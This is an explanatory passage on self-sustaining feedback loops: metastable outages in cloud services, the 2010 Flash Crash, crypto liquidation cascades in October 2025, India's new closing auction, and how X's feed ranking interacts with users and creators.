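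The length of the dip matters as well as its depth. If capacity had returned within ten seconds, no request would have timed out and the queue would have drained. Huang and colleagues found that this margin can be narrow when they ran MongoDB, a widely used database, on three servers. Their client program waited three seconds and retried up to four times. They briefly took away most of the main server's processing power and watched for 500 seconds.

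| Processing power removed | Duration | Normal load, requests a second | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 | Did not recover |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 | Recovered |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 | Recovered |

In the run that did not recover, the client was making about 20,000 attempts a second and getting about 600 useful answers. A difference of one second, or of two percentage points of processing power, determined whether the service recovered, so an operator who saw it survive one shock would learn little about whether it would survive the next.

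Not every retry storm lasts like this. In *RetryGuard* (2025), a test application on AWS with default retry settings had one, and DynamoDB took nearly 20 minutes to stabilise.

### Twenty-two failures in public reports

To find out whether metastable failures were common, Huang and colleagues went through hundreds of incident reports that cloud providers and smaller companies had published. They looked for a temporary trigger, a loop that kept the service overloaded afterwards, and typical remedies such as turning users away. They found 21 cases and added one from inside Twitter, for a total of 22 at 11 organisations. At least 4 of AWS's 15 major outages over a decade were metastable failures.

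Retries kept services down in more than half of the published cases. About 45% of the cases had more than one trigger, and engineers' mistakes and latent bugs were more common triggers than surges in load. Outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and the longest, at IBM, lasted just over three days.

In the Twitter case, the failure sustained itself without retries. A program has to clear out memory that it no longer needs, a job called garbage collection. During a load test at Twitter, extra load lengthened the queue of requests, which filled more memory and led to more garbage collection. This took processor time from the requests, so the service lost capacity and the queue grew longer still. The share of successful requests was still falling after engineers had cut the load to more than 20% below its level before the peak. The decline eventually stopped, but the share stayed below Twitter's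 target until they restarted the service.

Engineers who mistake the trigger for the whole cause can make the next failure worse. After an outage in 2013, the music service Spotify added detailed logging of failed requests to learn what had gone wrong. When load surged again, the logging increased the work each retry required. At AWS in 2014, storage servers overloaded a shared locking service with retries and then stopped retrying. Engineers concluded that the servers should have continued, but that change can strengthen the loop in which overload causes retries and retries add to the overload.

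The sample cannot be used to estimate how often metastable failures happen. Companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, and 12 of the 21 published cases came from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Many reports were too vague to establish whether a loop existed, so the researchers relied on judgement and marked several cases as only plausible. The AWS figure is a share of a known total, but 15 outages at one company are too few for a reliable rate. The search also favoured overload because the researchers were looking for it.

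### Loops that do not look like overload

That last limitation may be serious. *Modeling Metastability* (Farahbakhsh, Haeberlen and colleagues, 2025) says that load spikes, capacity drops and retry storms are "at most a small part" of the range of metastable behaviour. The paper bases this on experience of running a very large system and gives no count, so the claim is only a reason to look further.

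They define a metastable state by comparing two copies of a system, one that has been through a shock and one that has not. Both copies get the same input from then on, and if their outputs can keep differing forever, the shock put the first copy in a metastable state. The definition does not mention overload. They use a simple model of work flowing through queues to prove that metastability requires a feedback loop. A loop alone is not enough. An ordinary queue has one, because requests left over from one moment are still there at the next, but it empties once arrivals stop.

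The model also allows for a system that fails only when an input of five units is followed by an input of four. Larger surges would not trigger the failure, so a test that raised the load until something broke could miss it. Another system never settles and adds a burst to its output every second round. Farahbakhsh and colleagues have seen such oscillations in their own data centres.

*Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure on a commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called a cluster manager had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Each active server sent it a regular signal, called a heartbeat. When a heartbeat failed to arrive, the manager treated the server as crashed, put it to sleep and woke another. Then several servers did crash, and the rest became so busy that they missed heartbeats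 too, so the manager put those to sleep as well. Servers went to sleep at once but took longer to wake, so the load fell on even fewer of them. The replacements became overloaded in turn and were put to sleep. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

The manager and the servers each responded reasonably to the shock. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call the design problem a metastable fault: a circle of components in which each one's attempt to stabilise itself can destabilise the next. They prove that, under their model's assumptions, every metastable failure requires such a fault. But a system can have the fault and never fail, because the outcome also depends on the order of events. In the gaming case, the manager could delay each sleep command until the replacements were awake. In the retry example, the server could answer first attempts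 before retries. It would then answer all 700 new requests in time, with capacity left for 300 old ones, and the storm would die out without a cut in load.

Like the gaming platform's heartbeats, AWS's health checks removed working machines because of a misleading signal. AWS plans to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

### How far engineers can predict these failures

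In 2021 Bronson and colleagues wrote that metastable failures were much easier to explain in hindsight than to predict. Engineers can now predict some of them if they already know roughly where the feedback loop is.

*Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of tools developed at AWS. The one that needs the fewest resources is a mathematical model that tracks how many requests are in the queue and how many are waiting to be retried. For each pair of values, it calculates which way the service is most likely to move, and engineers see the results as a map of arrows. The arrows lead back to an empty queue on one side of a tipping point and to a full queue on the other.

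Their example is a server that can handle 10 requests a second and receives 5. Clients wait five seconds for a reply and retry up to five times. Each request can therefore turn into six, so by the rule of Huang and colleagues the server is certain to be stable only below about 1.7 requests a second. On the map, the tipping point is at about 40 requests in the queue with at least 30 waiting to be retried. A longer queue is supposed to save requests from rejection, but in a simulation it made a lasting failure possible. After a ten-minute surge to 15 requests a second, the server stayed stuck for the remaining half hour when its queue could hold 150 requests. With room for only 35, it recovered, because 35 requests take about 3.5 seconds to process and few clients reached their five-second limit.

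The map takes milliseconds to draw, so engineers can try thousands of settings. They check the suspicious ones in a simulation, which takes minutes, and then on real cloud machines running a dummy service, which takes hours. They stress-test the real service last. They need these checks because each step leaves out less of the real system than the one before. After the surge, the share of requests that were retries was 20% higher on the dummy service than in the simulation, and the researchers were still looking for the reason.

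In a follow-up, *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts how long recovery will take. They applied it to a server with a capacity of 10 requests a second, a load of 9.5 and up to three retries per request. After a surge, the server stayed congested for at least ten minutes. The model predicted that lowering the load to 8 would clear the queue quickly, and a simulation confirmed this. The worst-case rule would have required a cut to below 2.5, so an engineer using the model could serve many more customers during the recovery.

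They also modelled two servers in a row, based on a real service, in which the second received less than a fifth of the load it could handle. The map of this pair looked stable at first, but further calculation showed that the servers would take about ten million seconds, nearly four months, to settle into their long-run behaviour.

These models cover services that answer requests. Alvaro and colleagues report that three servers or fewer are enough to reproduce many of the problems seen in practice. The team can now find and reproduce such a problem in hours instead of weeks. But the models need adjusting against simulations before their numbers are reliable, and they assume that requests never travel in a circle between servers.

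In *Modeling Metastability*, Farahbakhsh and colleagues give a procedure that finds every metastable state in a model by comparing the system's possible states with its normal starting state. This search quickly becomes too large as the system grows. Three queues that each hold up to 10 requests have 1,331 possible states, but ten such queues have about 26 billion.

The software in the 2026 study of the gaming platform applied random shocks to a model of 40 servers instead of listing every state. It ran the model 1,000 times in about three minutes and drew a map that clearly showed the oscillation. The researchers had read the internal report on the incident and built both hidden causes, the missed heartbeats and the slow waking, into the model, so the result is only partly a prediction. Their redesigned cluster manager is stronger evidence. They proved that it would recover from any temporary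 set of crashes, and the design does not depend on knowing why heartbeats go missing. However, the proof assumes that servers stop being overloaded as soon as enough of them are active. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call their method a "modest first step" and note that real systems run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

Engineers also have to know what belongs in the model. In one reported incident, the air conditioning failed and a server overheated. A temperature controller put the server to sleep, but a load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. A model of this failure would have to include room temperature, which few designers of load-balancing software would think to add.

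Even a company that leads this research can miss a feedback loop in its own systems. In May 2025, Isaacs and colleagues at AWS wrote that they wanted to rule out metastable failures in every service the company managed, and that they were already examining the internal control services behind many large outages. Five months later, EC2's lease manager, a service of that kind, collapsed. AWS is now building tests that run the lease manager's recovery process at scale.

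## How trading algorithms amplify one another's selling

In a financial market, the feedback loops run through the programs of competing firms, and no firm can restart or slow down another firm's programs. By contrast, AWS could end its October 2025 outage by restarting machines and limiting their work, because it owned them.

Suppose an exchange's order book shows offers to buy 500 contracts at 1,100 and another 500 at 1,099.75. Someone who sells 700 contracts at once uses up all the offers at 1,100 and 200 at the next price, so the market price falls. The fewer offers there are, the further the same sale moves the price. Many of these offers come from market makers, who stand ready both to buy and to sell and earn the small difference between the two prices. They keep their holdings low because a price fall would cost them money. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell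 within fractions of a second and hold positions only briefly, also supply many of the offers. Neither group wants to keep what it buys, so the market has not absorbed a large sale until the contracts reach an investor who wants to hold them.

### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The Flash Crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 index of US shares. One contract was worth about $50,000 at the time, and it traded only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the day in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Most of the figures below come from that report's executive summary, reprinted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

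Worries about Greek debt had unsettled markets all day. By 2:30 pm in New York, offers to buy E-minis had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. At 2:32, a mutual fund company, which the press identified as Waddell & Reed, started a program to sell 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion to protect against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9% as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or how quickly the order was filled. It sold all 75,000 in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale of similar size, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours.

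High-frequency traders were probably among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 from 2:41 through 2:44, competing with the fund for the same buyers. The price fell 3% during that time. With few long-term buyers in the market, the high-frequency traders began trading contracts back and forth among themselves, which the regulators called a "hot potato" effect. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

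At 2:45:28 the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds. CME had designed the pause for when stop-loss orders might trigger one another and move the price more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause, but no trades occurred until an auction set a new starting price. Buyers returned, the price steadied, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

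Arbitrageurs had meanwhile spread the selling to the stock market. These firms profit from price gaps between markets, so they bought the cheap E-minis and sold shares, or units of SPY, a fund that holds the S&P 500 shares. SPY fell more than 6%. At about 2:45, many market makers' programs for individual shares stopped trading because prices had moved beyond preset limits. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, and whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave the firm with unwanted shares. Some firms resumed trading with fewer offers, and many withdrew completely.

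Anyone who had told a broker to sell at the market price might now find no genuine buyer. Some of these orders were filled at "stub quotes", placeholder offers as low as one cent that market makers posted only to satisfy a duty to quote a price. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were at prices at least 60% away from those securities' 2:40 prices, and the exchanges agreed after the close to cancel them. Even so, over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 were within 10% of their 2:40 price. At its low, the Dow Jones index was 9.16% below the previous day's close. According to testimony from the SEC, this drop was not enough to trigger the existing market-wide halt.

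### The volume loop

The fund's program treated high volume as a sign that the market could absorb more contracts, but some of that volume came from short-term traders reselling the fund's contracts to one another. A simplified model shows how this could speed up the selling.

Let V be the number of contracts traded in one minute, and B the number that everyone else would trade each minute if the fund were absent. In the next minute the fund sells 0.09V. If each contract it sells sets off m further trades, next minute's volume is

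B + 0.09(1 + m)V.

As long as 0.09(1 + m) is less than 1, volume settles at B ÷ (1 − 0.09(1 + m)).

| Further trades per contract sold, m | 0.09(1 + m) | Volume settles at |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.09 | 1.1 times B |
| 5 | 0.54 | 2.2 times B |
| 9 | 0.90 | 10 times B |
| 12 | 1.17 | Never settles |

Suppose B is 10,000. With m at 5, volume rises to 15,400 in the first minute, 18,316 in the second and 19,891 in the third, and levels off at about 21,700. The fund's sales more than double, from 900 contracts a minute to almost 2,000. With m at 12, volume reaches 92,000 after five minutes and 272,000 after ten. Volume levels off if m is below about 10, the point where 0.09(1 + m) equals 1, and grows faster and faster if m is above it. A retry storm has the same kind of threshold. When long-term investors are buying, m is close to zero because the first buyer keeps most contracts, but the people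 who set the 9% had no way of knowing what m would be that afternoon.

Albert Kyle, an economist who worked on the CFTC's data, describes the same loop in his slides, *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*. He writes that the hot potato trading sped up the fund's program and probably increased its effect on the price. Nobody has measured m. Volume per minute during the crash was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, which would require an m of about 8.7 if B had stayed constant. But B must have risen, because many other investors were selling, so m was probably lower.

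The regulators' own numbers show that the pace of the fund's selling cannot fully explain the fall in price. By the time of the pause, the program had sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. It sold the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, more than twice as fast, yet the price rose because buyers had come back. The fund was also not the only large seller. Long-term sellers as a group had sold more than 80,000 contracts net by the pause, and the fund accounted for less than half of that.

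### What the trading records showed

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, used CFTC records covering every account in the E-mini market to study more than 15,000 accounts from 3 to 6 May. They identified short-term intermediaries by their behaviour on the first three days, selecting accounts that traded regularly but kept their holdings small relative to their trading volume, both during the day and at its end. They labelled the 16 most active of these high-frequency traders and the others market makers.

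The two groups' combined net holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the fund wanted to sell more than twelve times that many. Intermediaries could hold a small part of the sale for a few minutes, but they could not replace investors willing to keep the contracts overnight.

Kirilenko and colleagues then tested whether the high-frequency traders behaved differently in the crash by measuring, second by second, how each group's holdings changed as the price changed. This relationship was essentially the same for high-frequency traders while the price was collapsing as on the previous days, but it changed for the market makers.

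High-frequency traders could do damage without changing their behaviour. On ordinary days they did about 34% of the selling that took up waiting offers to buy at the best available price. Their share was 55% of the last 100 contracts sold before that price dropped, and it fell to 15% at the new, lower price. They were good at selling just before a price fell, and in doing so they helped use up the last offers. New offers soon replace the old ones on a calm day, but few did on 6 May, so the same pattern of selling helped empty the order book. A regulator who inspected one of these programs on 5 May would have seen the same behaviour it showed on 6 May.

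In a 2014 version of their paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". The 2017 version draws no causal conclusions from its main comparison, because holdings and prices affect each other within the same second and the data cannot separate the two effects.

### Rival explanations

In the official account, arbitrage carried the fund's selling from futures into shares. In *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, Menkveld and Yueshen argue instead that arbitrage between markets broke down. An investor who sells in one market normally reaches buyers in all of them, because arbitrageurs buy there and sell elsewhere. If the arbitrageurs stop, the seller has only the local buyers, and the price has to fall much further to attract enough of them. An INSEAD Knowledge article about the research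 reports that prices stopped matching across trading venues just before the crash, and that the shares whose arbitrage failed first were also the first to crash.

That order of events is consistent with the breakdown having caused the crash, but it would also appear if something else, such as market makers withdrawing from certain shares, had disrupted both arbitrage and prices. Menkveld and Yueshen call their evidence "suggestive". The two accounts could also describe different minutes. Arbitrageurs told the regulators that they were still buying E-minis and selling shares up to 2:45:27, but the regulators thought that by the end prices were moving too fast for the arbitrageurs to buy enough.

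In Euromoney's *Securities trading*, Eric Hunsader, who runs the market data company Nanex, blames an unnamed trader rather than the fund. He says the trader bought 3,000 of the fund's contracts and resold them all within 50 milliseconds, using up ten levels of offers. Every related fund and share then had to change price at once, and the burst of data overwhelmed the systems that process it. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, defended the official findings. If Hunsader is right about the resale, it could still be one large example of the rapid reselling that the regulators described, so the two sides disagree partly about which step to call the cause.

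The US government offered another explanation in 2015, when it charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, with spoofing and alleged that his orders had contributed to the crash. Spoofing means placing large orders one intends to cancel so that other traders misjudge supply or demand. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea does not establish how far the orders moved the price that afternoon. The records that Kirilenko and colleagues used cannot show this either, because they list only completed trades. A later paper, whose abstract appears in beSpacific's *The Flash Crash: A New Deconstruction*, examined every order in the book to the millisecond, including those that never led to a trade. It concluded that the government's allegation was highly unlikely to be true.

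The cause of the crash is still in dispute, even though few complex failures have left such detailed records. One reason is that an order book records what each program did but not the rules it followed. The afternoon can't be rerun, and without those rules nobody can work out what the high-frequency traders' programs would have done if the fund had sold at half the pace or if Sarao had not traded. And if the crash needed thin trading, a seller who ignored price and traders who passed contracts to one another, then removing any one of them might have prevented it, so each side can present a different one as the cause. The CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton wrote in *Crash Cart* (2010) that "there was no one culprit".

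Kirilenko and colleagues wanted to estimate the costs that high-frequency traders impose on market makers, which might show whether fast trading makes markets more fragile. They could not do so because the CFTC closed academic access to the trading records after they published their first results.

### The crypto liquidations of October 2025

The fund's program ignored prices, but on cryptocurrency exchanges the danger comes from programs that must sell because the price has fallen. Most trading there in contracts linked to a coin's price is in perpetual futures, which never expire. A trader puts up a small amount of money, called margin, and gains or loses on a much larger position. With $1,000 of margin and a $10,000 position, a price fall of about 10% wipes out the trader's money (Chitra, 2025, *Autodeleveraging*). To avoid being left with the losses, the exchange's software automatically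 closes the position before the margin runs out. Closing it means selling, so one forced sale can set off the next, as with stop-loss orders.

On 10 October 2025 the US government announced large new tariffs on Chinese imports, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within 24 hours, the largest one-day total in crypto's history, according to *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026). Several exchanges also used auto-deleveraging, in which an exchange that cannot cover losing traders' debts forcibly closes winning traders' positions. *Autodeleveraging as Online Learning* (2026) names Hyperliquid and Binance among these exchanges. Hyperliquid closed $2.05 billion of positions this way that day. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) identifies three waves between 21:16 and 21:21 UTC, the first mainly in small coins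 and the third mainly in large ones such as Bitcoin and Ether.

It would be natural to suppose that a chain reaction did most of the damage. Hyperliquid makes this testable because it records every trade and forced sale on a public blockchain. Garcia Seuma (2026), in *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, used those records to calculate how many dollars of further forced selling each dollar of forced selling produced. This multiplier, λ, is the product of two measurements:

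λ = (price fall per dollar of forced selling) × (forced selling per unit of price fall).

In the first half hour, $100 million of forced sales lowered the price by about 0.33%, and that fall forced about $19.5 million of further sales, so λ was about 0.2. λ corresponds to 0.09(1 + m) in the volume loop, and the selling would run away only if λ were at least 1. At 0.2, each round of selling is a fifth the size of the one before, so an initial $100 million would grow to about $124 million in total. Garcia Seuma found λ below 0.2 in every period of the crash.

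A second estimate comes from comparing the $644 million of forced sales that reached the order book in the first half hour with the $733 million that had reached it after almost 16 hours. The ratio of 1.14 implies a λ of about 0.12. This estimate is weak because it counts all the sales in the first half hour as the initial shock. Liquidation programs act within seconds, so much of any chain reaction would have happened within that time.

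Hyperliquid's design partly explains the low multiplier. The exchange has a backstop, a pool of money that takes over failing positions so they don't have to be sold in the order book. It absorbed 63% of the forced selling after the crash began. In the worst minute it took $576 million out of $641 million, so only about a tenth reached the book, where it could push the price down further. Garcia Seuma predicts that exchanges without such a pool will have higher multipliers, and cites the $283 million that Binance paid to reimburse customers, but that payment shows that customers lost money, not how large the multiplier was.

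Garcia Seuma's λ leaves out the feedback loop between exchanges, in which a forced sale on Binance can lower the price on Hyperliquid and trigger liquidations there. Outsiders cannot measure this feedback directly because Binance has stopped publishing records of individual liquidations. In an earlier paper, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), Garcia Seuma had to infer Binance's forced sales from changes in the total of open positions.

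Garcia Seuma also tested whether the multiplier could serve as a warning, by checking whether price falls that began with a high λ led to proportionally more selling. Binance data from seven crashes since 2022, including the one in October 2025, showed no such relationship, although the test had about a 96% chance of detecting one of the expected size. In every crash, the market became less able to absorb sales, and the same amount of selling on Binance moved the price between 1.2 and 3.5 times as far as usual. Garcia Seuma concludes that the damage depends on the size of the shock, the number of positions that close at the prices it passes through, and how many buyers withdraw as the price falls, which becomes visible only once the crash has begun.

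### India's closing auction

Rules that an exchange adopts to make prices more reliable can also interact badly with traders' programs. Until August 2026, the official closing price of an Indian share was its volume-weighted average price over the last half hour of trading. Closing prices determine what mutual fund units are worth and what many futures and options pay out. India's market regulator, SEBI, thought large orders could distort this average too easily, so from 3 August it replaced the average with an auction for shares that have futures and options.

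Ordinary trading in these shares now stops at 3:15 pm. The exchange then collects orders and sets the single price at which the most shares can change hands. Order entry closes at a random moment between 3:28 and 3:30, which is meant to prevent last-second manipulation, according to Mint's *Why did Nifty 50 jump 200 points in the final minutes*.

On the first day, the Nifty 50, the main index of the National Stock Exchange (NSE), stood at about 24,573 when ordinary trading stopped. According to Outlook Money's *The Case Of CAS* (2026), its official close was 24,774. The gap was 0.8% that day and 0.6% the next, while index futures barely moved, so investors had probably not changed their minds about what the shares were worth. Business Today's *Explained* reports Goldman Sachs's view that many institutions had stayed away from the auction, which let modest orders move the price a long way.

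On 12 August SEBI's chairman, Tuhin Kanta Pandey, said the regulator had seen no manipulation. Business Standard's *Sebi sees no manipulation in closing auction session* (2026) also gives the regulator's figures for mutual funds' participation, which had risen from 5–6% on the first day to 20–25%. On 13 August, options on the Sensex, the index of the rival exchange BSE, expired at a value that depended on the auction.

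Value Research's *SEBI is fixing the auction. It should fix the right part* describes SEBI's interim order of 19 August, which alleges that two firms exploited this. In the first two seconds of the auction, a foreign investor placed orders to buy 666 million rupees' worth of shares in all 30 Sensex companies, at the highest price the rules allowed. These made up 99.9% of all buy orders in those seconds. At 3:26 it cancelled 981 million rupees of orders it had placed seven seconds earlier. It held options that would gain from a higher close. A local broker placed and cancelled large sell orders in a similar way. SEBI estimates that the Sensex closed 240 points too high, and that the trading lost 5.7 million rupees on shares but gained 36.8 million on options. The findings are provisional, and both firms may reply.

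NSE's chief executive, Ashishkumar Chauhan, said traders should retrain their algorithms instead of asking SEBI to change the auction (Lai, 2026, *NSE chief blames algos for India closing auction turmoil*). This is a reasonable response to the problems of the first days. Programs built for continuous trading had to deal with a new kind of session, and each order would move the price less if more firms took part. But 515 brokerage firms placed orders in the first auction, and each can retrain only its own programs. Retraining also wouldn't stop a firm that places and cancels orders deliberately, since its program may already be doing what the firm wants.

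Value Research defends the auction but blames one of its rules. Traders can no longer cancel orders to buy or sell at the market price after 3:25, but they can still cancel orders that name a price. The New York Stock Exchange stops cancellations ten minutes before the close, and Hong Kong bars them in the final minutes. A similar freeze in India would have prevented the 3:26 cancellation. Value Research also credits the auction with exposing the trades. The exchange publishes a provisional price every second, and SEBI noticed the sudden jumps and issued its order within six days. Under the old average, the same orders would have gone unnoticed among thousands of others.

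On 3 September SEBI said it would consult on a different part of the system, how futures and options settle on the day they expire, because of complaints about using the auction price. Value Research objects that a separate settlement price would give the same share two closing prices on one day. Arbitrage funds in India hold nearly 3 trillion rupees and depend on a share and its future finishing at the same price. If the two prices differed, those funds would face an unpredictable gap at every expiry, although they had nothing to do with the trades of 13 August.

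## How recommendation algorithms, users and creators change one another

On social media, recommendation algorithms, users and creators affect one another through clicks, replies and follows. The effects can take months to appear, whereas trading programs affect one another through prices, usually within seconds.

### The stages of a feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed, "For You". The accompanying notes describe the feed's stages in order (X, 2026).

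Candidate selection comes first, because no model could score every post on X for every user. Some candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows, so users control this part. The rest come from strangers, through a selection process that X's engineers control. One neural network turns the user's past activity into a list of numbers, another does the same for each post, and the software retrieves the posts whose numbers are closest to the user's. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that each request in the 2023 version gathered about 1,500 candidates, roughly half of them from followed accounts. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked or muted accounts.

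Next, a ranking model estimates how likely the user is to take each of 15 actions, such as liking a post, replying to it, or reporting it. The model is adapted from Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and the feed now depends on xAI's servers, according to Social Media Today. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Actions such as blocking the author have negative weights.

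X's staff choose the weights. In 2023 a reply counted 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. The weights that X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. Here is what that cut would do to two imaginary posts if the other two weights stayed the same:

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a repost | Chance of a reply | Score with reply at 13.5 | Score with reply at 5.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
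| Holiday photo | 20% | 2% | 0.5% | 0.188 | 0.145 |
| Political question | 4% | 0.5% | 1.5% | 0.228 | 0.100 |

The political question ranks first under the old weight and second under the new one, although the predictions are identical. Li and Gao distinguish forecasting what users will do from setting the weights, which they describe as a judgement about what each action is worth.

X's re-ranking rules then lower the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, so that one account does not fill the feed, and adjust the scores of posts from strangers. After the software picks the top posts, a moderation filter removes any that are deleted, violent or spam. Outsiders can inspect only part of this stage. According to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, X has kept private the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its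 rules, because it thinks spammers would exploit them.

Ads on X come from outside advertisers, and a separate part of X's software places them and keeps them away from sensitive posts.

A change at one stage can alter the results of another. If engineers start to retrieve more posts from strangers, an unchanged ranking model has to score kinds of posts that were rare in its training data. X has removed one such interaction by having its model score each candidate post separately, so a post's predicted probabilities don't depend on the other posts in the batch. They still depend on the user's history, which earlier feeds helped to shape.

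### How responses become training data

X says it has eliminated all hand-designed measures of relevance and lets its model learn from users' past behavior. But users can respond only to posts they have seen. Suppose a user would like 10% of the gardening posts and 10% of the music posts they were shown. The model estimates the music rate correctly but puts gardening at 5%, so it fills the feed with music. The user likes some of the music posts, which confirms the 10% estimate, but sees no gardening posts, so nothing corrects the 5% estimate. An engineer who checked the model's predictions against the recorded likes would find them accurate.

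Platforms can reduce this problem by showing some posts without strong evidence that users will like them. X tests new posts from accounts with fewer than 50,000 followers by showing them to strangers at around the sixteenth place in the feed, according to *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a late 2026 thread by Mick that explains changes in X's code to creators.

Creators respond to the weights too. In January 2026, the technology site PiunikaWeb (2026) advised them to write posts that make people want to reply, for example by leaving a question open or being slightly contrarian. On 19 November, X added labels for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of the reply label, the software does not count predicted replies when it ranks a post with that label. Mick could not confirm that the labels already affect ranking, because the last switch is missing from the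 public code, but warned creators that fishing for replies might now hurt them. Such advice shows that some people study each release and tell others how to adapt, but not how many creators follow it. X may also have had other reasons for its changes.

The weights also keep changing. By Mick's reading, the penalty for a predicted "not interested" click rose four times between August and late 2026, from 43.2 to 55.72, while a like counted for about 0.7. When Twitter first published its weights in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that platforms change them often, so a published table is useful only while the company keeps it up to date. A researcher who needs a year to collect and analyse data will probably describe a feed that no longer exists.

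This makes it hard to judge proposals for better ranking. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and simulated how posts from the 2024 US election would spread under different scoring rules. Replies made up 33% of engagement on posts that linked to low-credibility sites, compared with 46% on posts that linked to high-credibility sites. The algorithm scores each post with a weighted sum of predicted engagement, so many predicted likes can make up for few predicted replies. In the simulations, changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of low-credibility posts, and sometimes increased it. A rule that held a post back until it had enough predicted replies or quotes reduced that exposure without lowering total engagement.

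The rule is simple enough for a platform to try. But it would make replies a condition of reaching a large audience, and creators already receive advice on how to provoke replies. A low-credibility site might meet that condition by ending every post with a question, so the benefit seen in simulation could shrink once creators knew about the rule.

### Identical code, different results

Feedback through popularity can make a feed unpredictable even if nobody manipulates it and the code never changes. In a simple model, two equally good items, A and B, start with one click each. Each visitor clicks on one of them, with a probability equal to its share of all the clicks so far. A feed works roughly this way if it gives more space to whatever people have already clicked.

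The first visitor is equally likely to choose A or B. If that visitor picks A, A then has two of the three clicks, so the second visitor chooses A with probability 2/3. The probability that both visitors choose A is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability that both choose B is the same, which leaves a probability of 1/3 that A and B get one click each.

This pattern continues. After n visitors, A may have gained any number of new clicks from 0 to n, and all n + 1 results are equally likely. To see why, take any particular order of clicks in which A gets k of them. Its probability is

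k! × (n − k)! ÷ (n + 1)!,

where k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1. The order makes no difference to this number, and there are n! ÷ (k! × (n − k)!) possible orders. Multiplying the two gives 1 ÷ (n + 1), whatever k is. With many visitors, A's final share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Half the time, one of the two items ends up with more than three quarters of the clicks.

The share eventually settles. Once there are 1,000 clicks, another one moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The earliest visitors have most of the influence on which item leads. Whichever item the first visitor clicks has a 75% chance of being ahead in the long run. Someone who measured the market after 1,000 clicks would see only a stable favourite, and might look for a quality in the item that explains its lead.

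An auditor of the kind the EU's Digital Services Act requires for large platforms could read every line of this program and find no preference for A or B. The program's owner could not predict the winner either, but could predict the spread of possible results and narrow it. For example, if each item started with 100 clicks, A's final share would have about a 95% chance of falling between 43% and 57%. The result also depends on how strongly past clicks influence new ones. If visitors chose in proportion to the square of past clicks, one item would eventually get every new click. If they chose in proportion to the square root, the shares would move towards half each.

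In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested this kind of feedback on people. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 participants, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them. A fifth of the participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times others in their world had already downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero.

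The experiment ran twice, with about 700 people per world in each run. In the first run, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which is closer to a ranked feed.

In both runs, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently. Success was also less predictable, because a song's share of downloads varied more from one world to another. Some variation would arise by chance, since each world in the second run had only about 1,000 downloads, or 21 per song. To allow for this, Salganik and colleagues repeatedly split the independent group into random halves and compared them. The worlds differed from one another more than the halves did.

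Both effects were stronger in the second run. Comparing the two runs is less reliable than comparing results within each run, because the participants changed as well as the layout. The share of participants who were female rose from 36% in the first run to 74% in the second. The researchers did not think this mattered much.

Quality still had some effect. The researchers measured it by a song's popularity in the independent group. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The two-item model leaves quality out, so it exaggerates the possible effect of luck. *Leading the Herd Astray* describes a later experiment with 12,207 participants, in which the researchers reversed the popularity rankings shown to participants. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, although this did not hold for the market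 as a whole.

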